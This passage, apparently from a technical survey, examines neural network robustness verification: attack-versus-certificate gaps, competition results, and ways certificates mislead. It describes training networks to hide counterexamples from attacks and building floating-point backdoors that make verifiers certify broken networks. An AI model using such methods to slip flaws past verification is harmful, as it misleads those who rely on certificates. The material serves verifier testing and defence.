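On all four networks for which Zhang and colleagues plotted the comparison, BaB-Attack reached lower margins than the other attacks, even on inputs where it found no adversarial example. The other attacks had therefore stopped above the minimum margin on many of these inputs, though that minimum may still be positive.

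### How some undecided inputs turned out

Tjeng and colleagues introduced networks G and H in their paper and left a few inputs undecided on each. Comparing the totals in the two papers shows how most of those inputs were later resolved.

Tjeng and colleagues left 36 inputs undecided on network G. By 2022, verifiers and attacks had shown that 35 were robust and one was vulnerable, so nearly all of them had lacked only a finished proof. The same team left 31 inputs undecided on H, a much larger network. Of these, 27 turned out to be vulnerable and three robust, and one was still undecided in 2022, so the earlier search had missed counterexamples for most of them. Both networks had the same kind of certified training, so the training method would not have predicted how many of the undecided inputs were robust.

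The same comparison shows how much attacks had improved. On G, the PGD attack used by Tjeng and colleagues broke 909 of the 1,071 vulnerable inputs and missed the other 15%. The attacks used in 2022 broke all 1,071. On H, PGD broke 359 inputs and the later attacks broke 463.

### Certified training in 2026

More recent networks trained for verification also have small gaps. The table shows results for AD-CERT, a method from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that combines interval bounds with guidance from an adversarially trained teacher network. The last column gives the undecided inputs as a share of those that survived AutoAttack. At most this share of the survivors could be vulnerable.

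| Dataset | ε | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Gap (points) | Possibly vulnerable survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 | 0.02% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 | 2.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 | 9.5% |

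On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the gap is two images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the gap is smaller at the larger budget, ε = 8/255. The two CIFAR-10 rows describe different networks, and training for the larger budget probably constrains the network more tightly, which makes it easier to verify but less accurate. It classifies 53.69% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 79.21% for the other network.

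For a fixed network, a larger attack budget usually makes the proof harder. *FocusBranch* (2026) shows this for attacks that can change only a few pixels, each by any amount. The verifier succeeded on 99.8% of the candidate problems with three pixels, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five. On a 28-by-28 image, there are about 80 million ways to choose three pixels and 2.4 trillion ways to choose five. Two of the hardest networks were tested only with three pixels, so the drop would probably have been larger if they had also been tested with four and five.

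Even a gap of a few points between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can make it impossible to tell which of two training methods gives the more robust network. The AD-CERT paper compares AD-CERT with CC-DIST, trained in the same set-up, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. CC-DIST had the higher accuracy under AutoAttack, at 69.97% against 68.38%, but AD-CERT had the higher certified accuracy, at 65.20% against 59.80%. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures, and these ranges overlap, so either network could be the more robust one. Whichever it is, AD-CERT is better for someone who needs certificates.

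The teachers' results are much harder to interpret. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the teacher had 93.83% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 94.64% of the certified network it helped to train. But the teacher's certified accuracy appears as "≈ 0", because α,β-CROWN failed to verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. This is weak evidence for a figure near zero, because if those images are typical, the verifier might still certify up to 26% of images (at 95% confidence). Even then, most of the images on which the teacher withstood AutoAttack would remain undecided, and the similar AutoAttack figures don't show that the two networks are equally robust.

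Varying the strength of the interval bounds in training gives some indication of where such gaps come from. In the AD-CERT experiments on TinyImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack rose as the bounds got weaker, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. Most of the widening gap more likely comes from proofs becoming harder, since networks that survive more attacks are unlikely to have suddenly become fragile. But the same results could arise if weaker bounds also made counterexamples harder for AutoAttack to find.

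### The smallest change that fools the network

So far, the budget has been fixed and each input has been classified as robust, vulnerable or undecided. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues instead estimate each input's critical ε, the largest budget at which the robustness claim holds. The critical values for many inputs form the network's robustness distribution.

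A binary search runs the verifier at different perturbation budgets ε to narrow the range between the largest budget with a proof of robustness and the smallest with a counterexample. If the verifier times out at some budgets, the input remains undecided within the range that is left. The undecided share at a given ε is therefore the share of inputs whose remaining range contains that ε.

A distribution can reveal differences between networks that can't be seen at a single budget. On a sample of MNIST training images, one ordinary network had 93% robust accuracy at ε = 0.012, and another had 100%. At ε = 0.04, the first had 66% and the second had 49%. These figures come from a verifier, so the change in ranking isn't simply due to an attack working better on one network than on the other.

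Time-outs and other failures widened the range for only 61 of 2,301 image-network combinations across twelve small, fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. The ranges were often much wider with adversarial training or harder datasets. In the table, "no answer" means that the verifier had an hour for each budget it tried and did not settle the claim at any of them.

| Network | Ordinary training: no answer | Ordinary training: average range | PGD training: no answer | PGD training: average range |
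|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0% | 0.003 | 0% | 0.003 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0% | 0.010 | 0% | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22% | 0.007 | 47% | 0.046 |

Bosman and colleagues tried budgets 0.002 apart, and the MNIST figures are close to that spacing, so they are nearly as precise as the method allows. The range of 0.046 for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network is about 12/255, wider than the usual budget of 8/255. This range also excludes the 47% of images with no answer, so the uncertainty for the whole sample is greater.

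Part of this width may come from weak searches for counterexamples, because Bosman and colleagues took their upper limits from the verifier and did not run separate strong attacks. Running AutoAttack at each budget could lower some of these limits.

Verification was hardest near the critical ε, where the margin's minimum is close to zero and the bounds have to be very tight. Tjeng and colleagues report that PGD was also most likely to miss adversarial examples there. Many undecided inputs are therefore probably borderline at the chosen budget. An attack may estimate the critical ε of such an input quite accurately and still lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the input is robust at that budget.

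Estimating the missing values from the distribution of the known ones could be badly wrong, because the inputs with wide ranges are unlikely to be a random sample. The shape of the distribution is also uncertain. For 11 of the 12 ordinary MNIST networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve, but each test used only about 100 images and could have missed moderate departures from that shape. Many networks with adversarial training did not fit it.

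### Are strong attacks nearly exact?

On networks that verifiers can handle, strong attacks often find almost every vulnerable input, and the inputs left undecided then mostly reflect the weakness of verifiers. The attacks used in 2022 found every vulnerable input on G, and AutoAttack missed at most two on the AD-CERT network for MNIST at ε = 0.1. Across networks A to F, BaB-Attack broke only 88 of 3,200 undecided inputs.

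But those 88 successes are only a minimum count of the vulnerable inputs, because BaB-Attack is a search with a time limit. On F, the mixed-integer solver broke nine inputs in the same time limit, so the solver missed at least 17 of the 26 that BaB-Attack broke. BaB-Attack may have missed many more. On A, one of the smaller networks, BaB-Attack broke 43% of the undecided inputs. If the same share were vulnerable on F, about 514 of F's undecided inputs would have counterexamples, or 24% of its survivors, compared with the known 1.2%. We have no particular reason to expect the same share on both networks, but BaB-Attack's 2% success rate on F doesn't rule it out.

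The low miss rates also come mostly from networks that are easy to verify. These have few unstable ReLUs, so their margins may change more simply across the region, which could make them easier to attack too. But PGD still missed 43% of the vulnerable images on one easily verified MNIST network, where a complete verifier took about five seconds to settle each image.

We can't tell how robust F and AD-CERT's teachers are, but we know more about the other networks. On B, the attacks overestimated robust accuracy by at most 6.2 points, so B is certainly more robust than a network with 60% robust accuracy under the same attacks and budget. On A, the possible error is small enough to ignore for most comparisons.

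A small error in the average can matter a great deal for a particular input. On A, at least 0.24% of the inputs that survived the attacks are vulnerable. Of the 47 survivors that α,β-CROWN tried and failed to prove robust, at least 20 are vulnerable, so an input in this group has at least a 43% chance of having a counterexample.

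## Counterexamples that strong attacks do not find

Gradients can't guide an attack if the margin stays flat until the search is very close to the counterexample. A network with one input and three ReLUs is enough to show this.

### A counterexample in a narrow strip

Let the input *x* be anything from −1 to 1. Pick a point *p* in that range and a small width *w*, and define

$$t(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-p+w) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-p-w), \qquad m(x) = 1 - \frac{2}{w}\,t(x),$$

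where *m* is the margin. To the left of *p* − *w*, all three ReLUs output zero, so *t* is zero. To the right of *p* + *w*, all three are active and their terms cancel. In between, *t* climbs in a straight line to *w* at *x* = *p* and then drops back to zero. The margin is therefore 1 everywhere outside a strip of width 2*w*, and it dips to −1 at *p*. The network is wrong for every *x* within *w*/2 of *p*.

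When *w* = 0.0001, the strip takes up one ten-thousandth of the range. If PGD starts outside it, the gradient is exactly zero and the search never moves. With 1,000 random starts, the chance that at least one lands in the strip is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 starts.

An attack that lands in the strip may still not find a counterexample. The gradient there points towards *p*, but a step of 0.01 is 50 times the width of the strip, so it moves *x* past *p* and back onto the flat part. AutoAttack's APGD shortens its steps, but only from 2 to about 0.008 over 100 iterations. With steps this long, the attack succeeds only if a random start is already a counterexample, and 1,000 starts have about a 4.9% chance of including one. Square Attack gets no guidance outside the strip either, because every input there has the same margin.

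An exact method finds *p* immediately. The ReLUs switch on at *p* − *w*, *p* and *p* + *w*, which a solver can calculate from the network's weights. These points divide the range into four pieces, and the margin is linear on each, so its lowest value on a piece is at one of the ends. The five endpoints have margins of 1, 1, −1, 1 and 1, so the third, *p*, is the counterexample. Making *w* smaller makes *p* harder for an attack to find but no harder for the solver, at least until rounding errors matter.

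Inside the strip, the margin changes by 20,000 for each unit of *x*, which is far steeper than we would expect of an ordinary trained network. Limiting the slope makes a counterexample harder for an attack to miss. If the margin is −*a* at some input and never changes faster than *L* per unit, every input within *a*/*L* of that input is also a counterexample. The strip can therefore be narrow only if the network is steep or the margin stays close to zero there.

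### How volume shrinks with dimension

A network with more inputs can have a counterexample that is hard to find without being so steep. A box with sides a tenth as long as the region's fills a tenth of the region in one dimension, a hundredth in two, 10⁻¹⁰ in ten, and 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, which has one dimension per pixel.

We can build a network with its only counterexamples inside such a box. Give each of ten inputs its own point *p*ᵢ and its own function *t*ᵢ, set *w* = 0.1, and let

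$$m(x) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{t_i(x_i)}{w} - 9\right).$$

Each term in the sum lies between 0 and 1, so the sum exceeds 9 only when all ten terms are above zero. That happens only inside a box of side 0.2 around *p*. Outside the box, the margin is 1 and the gradient is zero. The slope for each input is now at most 20 instead of 20,000.

This limits any attack that only computes scores and gradients at inputs it chooses. If the region is divided into ten billion such boxes and the counterexample is centred in one of them, chosen at random, each input tried in a wrong box rules out only that box. After *k* tries, the chance of having found the counterexample is at most *k*/10¹⁰, so five million gradient steps succeed at most 0.05% of the time. A solver that also uses the weights can do far better. When the last ReLU is active, the margin is a sum of ten separate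 one-input functions with four linear pieces each, so the solver needs to check only 40 pieces.

In trained networks, small volume defeats random search much more often than it defeats gradients. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an image at distance *r* from a flat boundary between two classes. They add random changes drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ, and prove that the chance of crossing the boundary shrinks exponentially with the number of input values, *n*. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball with radius √(δ² − *r*²), so the chance is at most

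$$\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{r^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, and noise up to twice as long as the smallest successful change, this is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰.

Sutton and colleagues then compared the two kinds of search on ordinary networks. They first ran a gradient attack on each image. When it succeeded, they tried 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the attack's change. The last three columns of the table give the share of the attacked images for which at least one random change also caused a misclassification.

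| Test images | Broken by gradient attack | Random, up to 2× | Random, up to 5× | Random, up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes at a time | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Traffic signs, two classes at a time | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94% | – | – | 2.5% |

The 41% figure is far higher than a flat boundary allows. At ten times the distance, the formula gives a chance of about 0.02% that any of 2,000 random changes crosses the boundary. Either the real boundaries curve towards many of the images, or the gradient attack overestimated the distance to them. Either way, the gradient attack broke most of these images with much smaller changes. For a gradient attack to miss a counterexample as well, the surrounding margins must not lead towards it.

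### Training networks to hide counterexamples

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to have counterexamples that strong attacks do not find, so that they could test verifiers. (This is a different Zhou from the one who worked on cutting planes for branch and bound.) When a verifier returns "proved" on a hard problem and nobody can find a counterexample, there is usually no way to tell whether the proof is correct. If the benchmark's designers planted a counterexample themselves, they know that a "proved" result is wrong.

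Zimmermann and colleagues, as described earlier, planted counterexamples that a competent attack should find. SoundnessBench needs counterexamples that strong attacks miss, because many verifiers run an attack first and don't attempt a proof if it finds a counterexample.

Each network learns 20 random points with random labels from two classes. The points have 10, 25 or 75 input values, and the budget is 0.2 or 0.5. Ten of the points get a planted counterexample, and the other ten are regular points that may be robust. To plant a counterexample, Zhou and colleagues move every input value up or down at random by 98% to 100% of the budget, which puts it near a corner of the permitted region. They then train the network with a two-part loss.

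The first part keeps the planted counterexamples wrong. For a network with *n* = 10 of them, it amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{planted}} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{0,\; m(x_i+\delta_i) + 0.01\},$$

where δᵢ is the planted change to point *x*ᵢ. Once the margin there reaches −0.01, this part of the loss is zero and stops pushing. Cross-entropy would keep lowering the margin, and Zhou and colleagues found that a very negative margin makes a counterexample more obvious to attacks. The cap keeps the network only slightly wrong, so it doesn't need a very steep slope around the counterexample.

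The second part is adversarial training on all 20 points, with PGD as the attack. The two parts conflict. Correcting the network at the latest attacked point tends to break it again at points that PGD found in earlier epochs (passes through the training data). Zhou and colleagues therefore keep a window of past changes, *W*ᵢ, which holds those from the most recent 300 epochs, and train on all of them:

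$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{2n} \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{\delta\in W_i} \mathrm{CE}(x_i+\delta).$$

Training lasts 5,000 epochs, with up to 150 PGD restarts of 150 steps each. Training gradually removes every slope that leads PGD to a counterexample, while the first part of the loss keeps the planted counterexamples in place.

After training, the 26 networks misclassified all 260 planted points, as intended. Zhou and colleagues then ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, followed by AutoAttack, and kept only the 206 hidden counterexamples, which the attacks did not find. On ten of the networks, all ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden, and the attacks found no counterexamples for the regular points either. Under attack, these networks have 100% robust accuracy on their 20 points, but their true robust accuracy is at most 50%.

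The hidden counterexamples lie very close to inputs that the network classifies correctly. Zhou and colleagues used PGD to estimate how far each planted counterexample is from the decision boundary on two of the networks. The mean distance was 0.00026 on a convolutional network with a budget of 0.5 (about 0.05% of the budget) and 0.00073 on a small vision transformer with a budget of 0.2 (about 0.4%). The true distances could be even smaller, since PGD may miss the nearest point on the boundary. However, these figures measure only the shortest distance to the boundary, and the misclassified region may extend further in other directions.

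### How verifiers did on the same networks

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou and PyRAT) with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes each, one that splits neurons and one that splits input ranges, and used both the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou.

The verifiers rarely found the hidden counterexamples. They found none on the vision transformers, and the best average any verifier reached on a plain convolutional architecture was 3.6%. The highest average overall was 65%, for α,β-CROWN on the networks with sigmoid activations, but this covers only two networks. α,β-CROWN found the only hidden counterexample on one and three out of ten on the other.

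In most cases, the verifiers reached no answer. That isn't a mistake, but it doesn't distinguish the points with hidden counterexamples from the regular ones. On the networks with three convolutional layers, α,β-CROWN in its neuron-splitting mode proved 7 of the 40 regular points robust and found one of the 36 hidden counterexamples. So at least half of the points it left undecided had a counterexample. By comparison, BaB-Attack found counterexamples for under 3% of the undecided inputs on the more ordinary networks in the previous section.

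Some verifiers also returned "proved" when a hidden counterexample existed. The table shows the number of these false proofs. Where there are two numbers, the first is for splitting neurons and the second for splitting input ranges.

| Networks | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, average pooling | 20 | 10 / 7 | 10 / 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
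| Convolutional, tanh | 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Convolutional, sigmoid | 11 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | not supported | 19 | not supported |
| All others | 137 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors on average pooling all came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use to compute their bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across the image and outputs the average of the values inside it. The stride is how far the window moves each time. The library treated the stride as if it always equaled the width of the window, so when the two differed, it computed wrong bounds without warning. The test cases helped the library's developers fix the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Before that, a user who checked one verifier's proof with the other could have received the same false answer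 from both.

The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, but its developers suspect the way it interacts with part of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. The same version had returned "proved" on every vision-transformer problem at the 2023 competition. No other tool could refute those answers at the time, although the organisers later found them unsound.

A verifier that makes no errors on SoundnessBench could still have serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input region and the computed bounds. On four networks, they had to shrink them by 26% to 50% before either tool returned a false proof. In another test, they made the tools skip randomly chosen cases in branch and bound, and had to skip at least 38% of them to get a false proof. These networks are hard to verify, so a slightly broken verifier probably runs out of time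 before it completes a false proof.

### Better searches in 2025 and 2026

Whether a counterexample is hidden depends on the search method. In 2025, the organisers of the verification competition added a set of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 and returned "proved" on another 12. CORA found none and returned "proved" on 18.

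Those 30 "proved" answers earned full points under one scoring rule and counted as wrong under another. The rules differed in whether the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth when they checked counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues explain that rounding can make a network's scores for the same input differ slightly between hardware. Close to the boundary, that difference can decide whether an input counts as a counterexample.

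The 2026 competition had 60 problems on two new networks. The table gives the results from Ladner and colleagues. The last column includes wrong answers and missing or invalid counterexamples.

| Tool | Counterexamples found | Proved | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| N2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
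| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples only with PGD, found none, although at least 45 of the problems have one. The best tools now find most of these counterexamples, a large improvement on 2024. But the α,β-CROWN team also proposed these problems and knew how they were made, so its success may not carry over to counterexamples that someone else hides in a different way. Vibecheck is better evidence of general progress, because a separate team built it in two months, mostly with an AI coding agent.

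### Do planted counterexamples tell us about ordinary networks?

SoundnessBench proves that counterexamples can escape strong attacks, but its networks are a poor guide to how often this happens in practice. Their data are random, each network learns only 20 points, and the loss forces it to be wrong at ten chosen places. Zhou and colleagues compare their approach to fuzzing, in which programmers feed software artificial inputs to expose bugs. The comparison justifies using SoundnessBench to test verifiers, because a false proof reveals a bug whatever the data look like, but it doesn't justify using the benchmark to estimate how often AutoAttack misses counterexamples on an image classifier.

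Hiding the counterexamples also took deliberate effort. Zhou and colleagues repeated the training on four settings of one architecture, with five random seeds each. On average, between 5.8 and 10 of the ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden with the cap on the margin, and at most 1.2 without it. The length of the window mattered even more. With a window of one epoch, which makes the second part of the loss plain adversarial training, no planted counterexample stayed hidden in any of the 20 runs. None stayed hidden with a window of ten epochs either.

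One reply is that ordinary adversarial training also optimises a network against attacks, so any counterexamples that remain are disproportionately ones PGD has trouble finding, even if nobody meant to hide them. BaB-Attack has found some of these counterexamples in adversarially trained networks.

The runs with a one-epoch window count only partly against this reply. In those runs, the counterexamples had to stay at chosen points, where PGD could find them, whereas ordinary training can leave them anywhere PGD happens not to search. But nothing in ordinary training preserves counterexamples, so they may disappear altogether. The reply therefore gives a reason to expect some hidden counterexamples in ordinary networks, but no estimate of how many. The miss rates measured on ordinary networks are much better evidence of that number than SoundnessBench.

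SoundnessBench matters more when the network's developer had a reason to pass the test. A developer who trains many versions of a network and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score is also selecting for counterexamples that AutoAttack misses. A dishonest supplier could deliberately use a training method like SoundnessBench's. In both cases, an attack's miss rate on other developers' networks could be much lower than its miss rate on the network being tested.

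### Limits on any efficient test

Since exact verification is NP-complete, no attack can be both fast and certain to find every counterexample unless P = NP. But counterexamples in networks built from hard problems are not necessarily hard to find. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random logic puzzles, much like those in the proof of NP-completeness. Fifty of the puzzles have a solution, so the networks that encode them have a counterexample. Ten of the 13 tools found counterexamples for at least 49 of these networks, and even SuperSimple found them for 34 with PGD alone.

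A deliberately hidden weakness can be much harder to find than one hidden by a random puzzle. Goldwasser and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain weaknesses that no efficient test can find.

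## How certificates can mislead

A certificate establishes that a network is safe only if the verifier has no bugs, the deployed network computes what the proof assumes, and the proved property covers the changes the network will encounter. Any of these conditions can fail without changing the certificate.

### Wrong answers at the verification competition

In 2023, Marabou gave unsound "proved" answers on every vision-transformer problem, a result that a program could have matched by printing "proved" without reading the network. The errors were hard to catch because the benchmark's designers had removed the images on which PGD, with 1,000 restarts, found an adversarial example. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

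The scoring does little to discourage false "proved" answers, because they usually incur the 150-point penalty only when another tool supplies a counterexample. If the chance of that is *p*, a "proved" answer earns 10(1 − *p*) − 150*p* points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is below 1/16. Even an arbitrary "proved" answer therefore gains points on average when no tool can find a counterexample. A bug that produces false proofs gains the same points, even if no team guesses on purpose.

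False proofs also lower the other tools' scores, because the organisers scale the scores on each set so that the best tool gets 100. ACT's 200 "proved" answers on the transformers in 2026 reduced α,β-CROWN's score there to 61.5. Those answers may be correct, but on the CIFAR-100 residual networks, ACT proved only 35 problems, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127, so ACT's perfect result on the transformers deserves an independent check.

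The 2025 results show how much can depend on the rule for accepting counterexamples. The table shows the number of penalised answers in the main track under the two rules Kaulen and colleagues used, one without the tolerance of one millionth and one with it.

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
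| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

Each tool was credited with the same number of counterexamples under both rules. The whole difference comes from 433 "proved" answers that counted as correct under one rule and wrong under the other. Most came from SobolBox, one of the tools that give only statistical answers.

On the CIFAR-100 networks, NNV returned "proved" on 190 of 200 problems and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradicted each other at least 19 times. Both tools kept full points and NNV ranked first when no tolerance was applied, but NNV ranked last with the tolerance. NNV's use of sampling on larger networks may explain its errors.

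A borderline counterexample leaves some doubt about which tool is right. There was no such doubt on the set with hidden counterexamples, since its designers stated that all 50 problems had a counterexample. When scored without the tolerance, the 30 "proved" answers from NeuralSAT and CORA kept their points only because the scoring relied on the counterexamples that tools submitted, not on the known answers. In 2026, using known answers was still only an idea for future competitions.

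The organisers changed how they check counterexamples that year. A tolerance on the input can enlarge the permitted region and make a true certificate look false, so a counterexample's input must now satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output then misses the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise another tool's "proved". This protects sound verifiers from rounding errors, but a false proof also keeps its points if every counterexample found is within that 0.0001 margin.

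The 2026 penalties are a poor measure of how many proofs were false, because they also include invalid and missing counterexamples. Agate had 955 penalties, by far the most, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that processed them.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers prove a property of the network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In single precision, which many networks use, the next number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 2²⁴ + 2.

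Suppose a network has one input *x* between 0.6 and 1, and computes its margin as

$$m(x) = (x + 2^{24}) - 2^{24} - 0.5 .$$

Over the real numbers, the large terms cancel and the margin is *x* − 0.5, which is at least 0.1, so the robustness claim is true. But in single precision, *x* + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴ for every *x* in the range. The computed margin is therefore always −0.5, and the deployed network is wrong on every input in the range.

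Careful rounding in the verifier helps only if the verifier calculates the same way as the deployed network. Interval arithmetic rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In single precision and in the order shown, it puts *x* + 2²⁴ between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and the margin between −0.5 and 1.5, so the verifier correctly returns "unknown". In double precision, it puts the margin between about 0.1 and 0.5, so the verifier returns "proved". The verifier also returns "proved" in single precision if it subtracts the two large numbers before adding *x*.

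Two papers from 2021 exploited numerical errors to fool verifiers. Zombori and colleagues built a network that causes errors in the verifier's mixed-integer programming solver. Jia and Rinard exploited differences in precision between the verifier and the deployed network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) extended this to the order of operations. They prove that bounds valid for the network in real-number arithmetic can exclude outputs that a deployed network produces when it adds the same numbers in a different order.

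They also built backdoors triggered by the computer's arithmetic rather than by the image. A hidden neuron calculates a sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. This value determines whether the rest of the network changes its predictions. One of their MNIST networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another backdoor depended on the order of additions, which can change with the number of images processed together. Running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, the network with this backdoor classified 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

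Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images. A configuration passed only if it certified none of the images. All ten failed on the precision backdoor and the hardest of three order backdoors, but passed on the easiest order backdoor.

The hardest order backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried, so a user could object that those false certificates did no harm. They reply that nobody can easily list every order a complex system might use, so a verifier should allow for all of them. That is a reasonable demand if the supplier may be dishonest. For an honestly trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny, and the certificates most at risk are those with a minimum margin close to zero.

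An operator can allow for small rounding errors by proving a slightly stronger property. If rounding changes each score by at most δ, the margin changes by at most 2δ, so a proof that the real-number margin exceeds 2δ also covers the deployed network. However, this leaves more inputs undecided. The bound δ must also be proved. In the example above, the error is 0.6 to 1, so anyone who assumed a typical error of 0.00001 would accept a false certificate.

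Another option is to fix the precision, the rounding rule and the order of every operation, and have the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network. But fixing the order can prevent the parallel computation that makes graphics processors fast. They suggest that when the order can vary, finding the one that gives the lowest output is probably NP-hard, because a closely related problem is. Fixed-point arithmetic is also an option, since its rounding error is bounded.

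PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU, though they entered it in the 2026 competition on a machine with a GPU. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses floating-point soundness for certificates based on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

### Changes outside the certified region

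Even a perfect proof about the deployed program covers only the stated property. For the MNIST 7 with ε = 0.05, moving the digit one pixel to the right can turn pixels at its edges from black to white, a change twenty times the permitted amount. People would still see a 7, but the certificate doesn't cover the shifted image.

Regions based on realistic changes can be very small too. One set of competition problems concerns a camera that moves or turns slightly indoors. In one example, the camera may move 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre), which is much less than a robot's camera will move in normal use. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 problems in 2026.

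For text, even choosing the region is difficult. Another set of problems represents each sentence as 30 numbers and uses the smallest box around the paraphrases that its designers generated. A certificate for the box doesn't cover paraphrases outside it. Points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence that a person could write, so the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found in 662 of the 1,080 boxes aren't necessarily harmful sentences.

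Sometimes the proof also covers only a simplified version of the system. One set of problems is about whether a network can keep a small drone stable, but it replaces the drone's equations of motion with a second network trained to approximate them. If the approximation is poor, a correct proof of stability may not apply to the real drone. In another set, the designers replaced the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network to make verification easier. Both simplifications are sensible for developing verifiers, but the results don't certify the original systems.

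Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. They say that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, and that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks. They also describe a "paradox of detection without distinction".

Users could expect too much from certificates issued while a system is running. Suppose an attacker changes each pixel of the MNIST 7 by up to 0.12, and the network labels the result "1". The system receives only the altered image, and a verifier might correctly prove that every image within 0.05 of it also gets the label "1". The certificate is true even though the label is wrong, because it certifies only that the label is stable. On a test set, the tester knows the correct class and can avoid mistaking a stable label for a correct one.

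Cullen and colleagues direct their criticism at certification researchers and propose steps to make the methods more useful. A narrow guarantee can still be valuable where the region matches a known threat, such as sensor error with a firm limit. Regions can also be large, as with the aircraft networks, whose properties cover whole ranges of flight conditions, not just small changes to one recorded situation.

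Richer specifications can bring the proved property closer to what the user needs. The competition's original format, VNN-LIB 1.0, couldn't express properties that compare two runs of a network, such as that raising an input never lowers the output. Designers sometimes worked around such limits by building part of the property into the network. The format also had no standard program for reading it, so each team wrote its own, and tools differed slightly in what they accepted. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, supports properties that involve several networks and has a formal grammar and shared software for reading specifications.

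Fewer tools can handle these properties. Of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, between two and five solved any problems in each of the four sets available only in the new format. One set tested monotonicity on versions of the aircraft networks, and four tools found counterexamples for all 50 problems. On the original aircraft properties, 139 of 186 checks had ended in a proof. Those proofs gave no assurance about monotonicity, and someone had to think of that property before any tool could test it.

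### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can guard against its own bugs by writing out a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. The first toy network from the section on verifiers shows what such a proof could contain. Write *y*₁ and *y*₂ for the outputs of its two ReLUs, and suppose that a counterexample exists. The following must then all hold:

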